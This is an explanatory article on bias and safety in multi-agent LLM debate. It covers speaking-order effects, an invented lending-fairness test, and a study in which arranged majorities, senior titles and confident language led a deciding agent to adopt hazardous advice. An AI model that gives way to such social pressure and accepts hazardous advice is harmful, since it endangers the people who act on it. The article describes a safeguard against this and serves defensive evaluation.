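When agents speak in turn, the first has an advantage. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) teamed two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model and had them answer 798 exam questions. They tested ten such combinations, each over four rounds with a final majority vote.

| | Stronger model speaks first | Stronger model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements the stronger model won | 79.8% | 58.8% |
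| Team's accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The stronger model alone scored 62.3%, so the weaker agents improved the result in either order. Prompting the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last raised its share of wins by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. When the weaker agents were also prompted to be more agreeable, the stronger model gained still more influence, but the team was less accurate than with the first change alone.

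If the first speaker's influence extends to social judgements, a biased agent will do most harm in that position. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and a more capable model is not necessarily a fairer one. The advantage also depends on the format, since they cite an experiment in which agents wrote their views independently and the views placed later had more influence. Having agents write first drafts separately, then shuffling the drafts, would avoid giving one agent a permanent advantage. Mixing different models does not by itself remove the effect of order, since every team Xu and colleagues tested was already mixed.

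### Committing to the evidence before the debate

*When Debate Amplifies Risk* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger safeguard, in which the deciding agent reaches a provisional answer from the evidence before it reads the discussion. In each of 100 cases, web sources mixed safe and hazardous advice, five agents debated the case, and another agent made the final decision. The researchers kept the question and sources the same and varied only the debate. The table shows how often DeepSeek's model adopted the hazardous advice.

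| Debate | Ordinary decision | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Agents of equal status, balanced evidence | 0% | 0% |
| One of five agents supports the hazardous advice | 0% | 0% |
| Three of five support it | 100% | 2% |
| A supporter has a senior title | 86% | 0% |
| Supporters sound certain, opponents hedge | 100% | 0% |

Neutral debate did no harm in these cases. The failures came from majorities, titles and confident language that the researchers had arranged. Telling agents to resist peer pressure was a poor substitute for the safeguard, because it led to unusable output 81% of the time when they were under pressure from a majority.

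The safeguard also hides names and titles and allows the deciding agent to change its provisional answer only if the debate produces new evidence. When the researchers removed its parts one at a time, removing the early commitment raised the worst rate of hazardous decisions the most, from 5% with the full safeguard to 16%. (The full safeguard scored 2% in the main test, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Leaving names and titles visible gave a worst rate of 4%, so hiding them added little once the agent had committed to an answer. Forbidding unsupported changes outright reduced the rate to 0%.

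The method works well here because the model rejected the hazardous advice in every case when it judged the evidence alone. An agent that starts with a stereotype would commit to a biased answer, and the rule against changing that answer could keep it from accepting another agent's valid objection. Early commitment can therefore protect a fair agent from a biased team, but a developer first has to check that the agent is fair on its own.

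### Testing a team against its members

A useful test is to run the same cases through each member alone and then through the whole system, with the same information and the same instruction to give reasons. A majority vote among the members' separate answers shows what the team gains from having several opinions without discussion. In the invented results below, a lender runs this test on 1,000 creditworthy applicants from each of two groups and records how many are wrongly refused.

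| | Group A | Group B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| Agent 2 alone | 12% | 14% | 2 points |
| Agent 3 alone | 11% | 15% | 4 points |
| Majority of separate answers | 7% | 10% | 3 points |
| Whole team, after discussion | 5% | 11% | 6 points |

The team has a wider gap between the groups than any of its members, yet it wrongly refuses fewer people in both groups than any member does. Compared with the vote, discussion helped group A and slightly harmed group B. The lender could have the three agents vote without discussion, but more people in group A would then be wrongly refused. Whether that is better depends on how much weight the lender gives to equal treatment compared with the total number of errors.

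Each of the last two gaps has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a 3-point difference is still somewhat uncertain even with 2,000 applicants. Because the applicants are the same in every row, the lender can count how many in each group gained or lost a loan after the discussion. This is more precise than treating the two gaps as if they came from different people. The lender should also repeat the test with the agents in different orders. If one order widens the gap, removing one agent or one link at a time can show where the change occurs.
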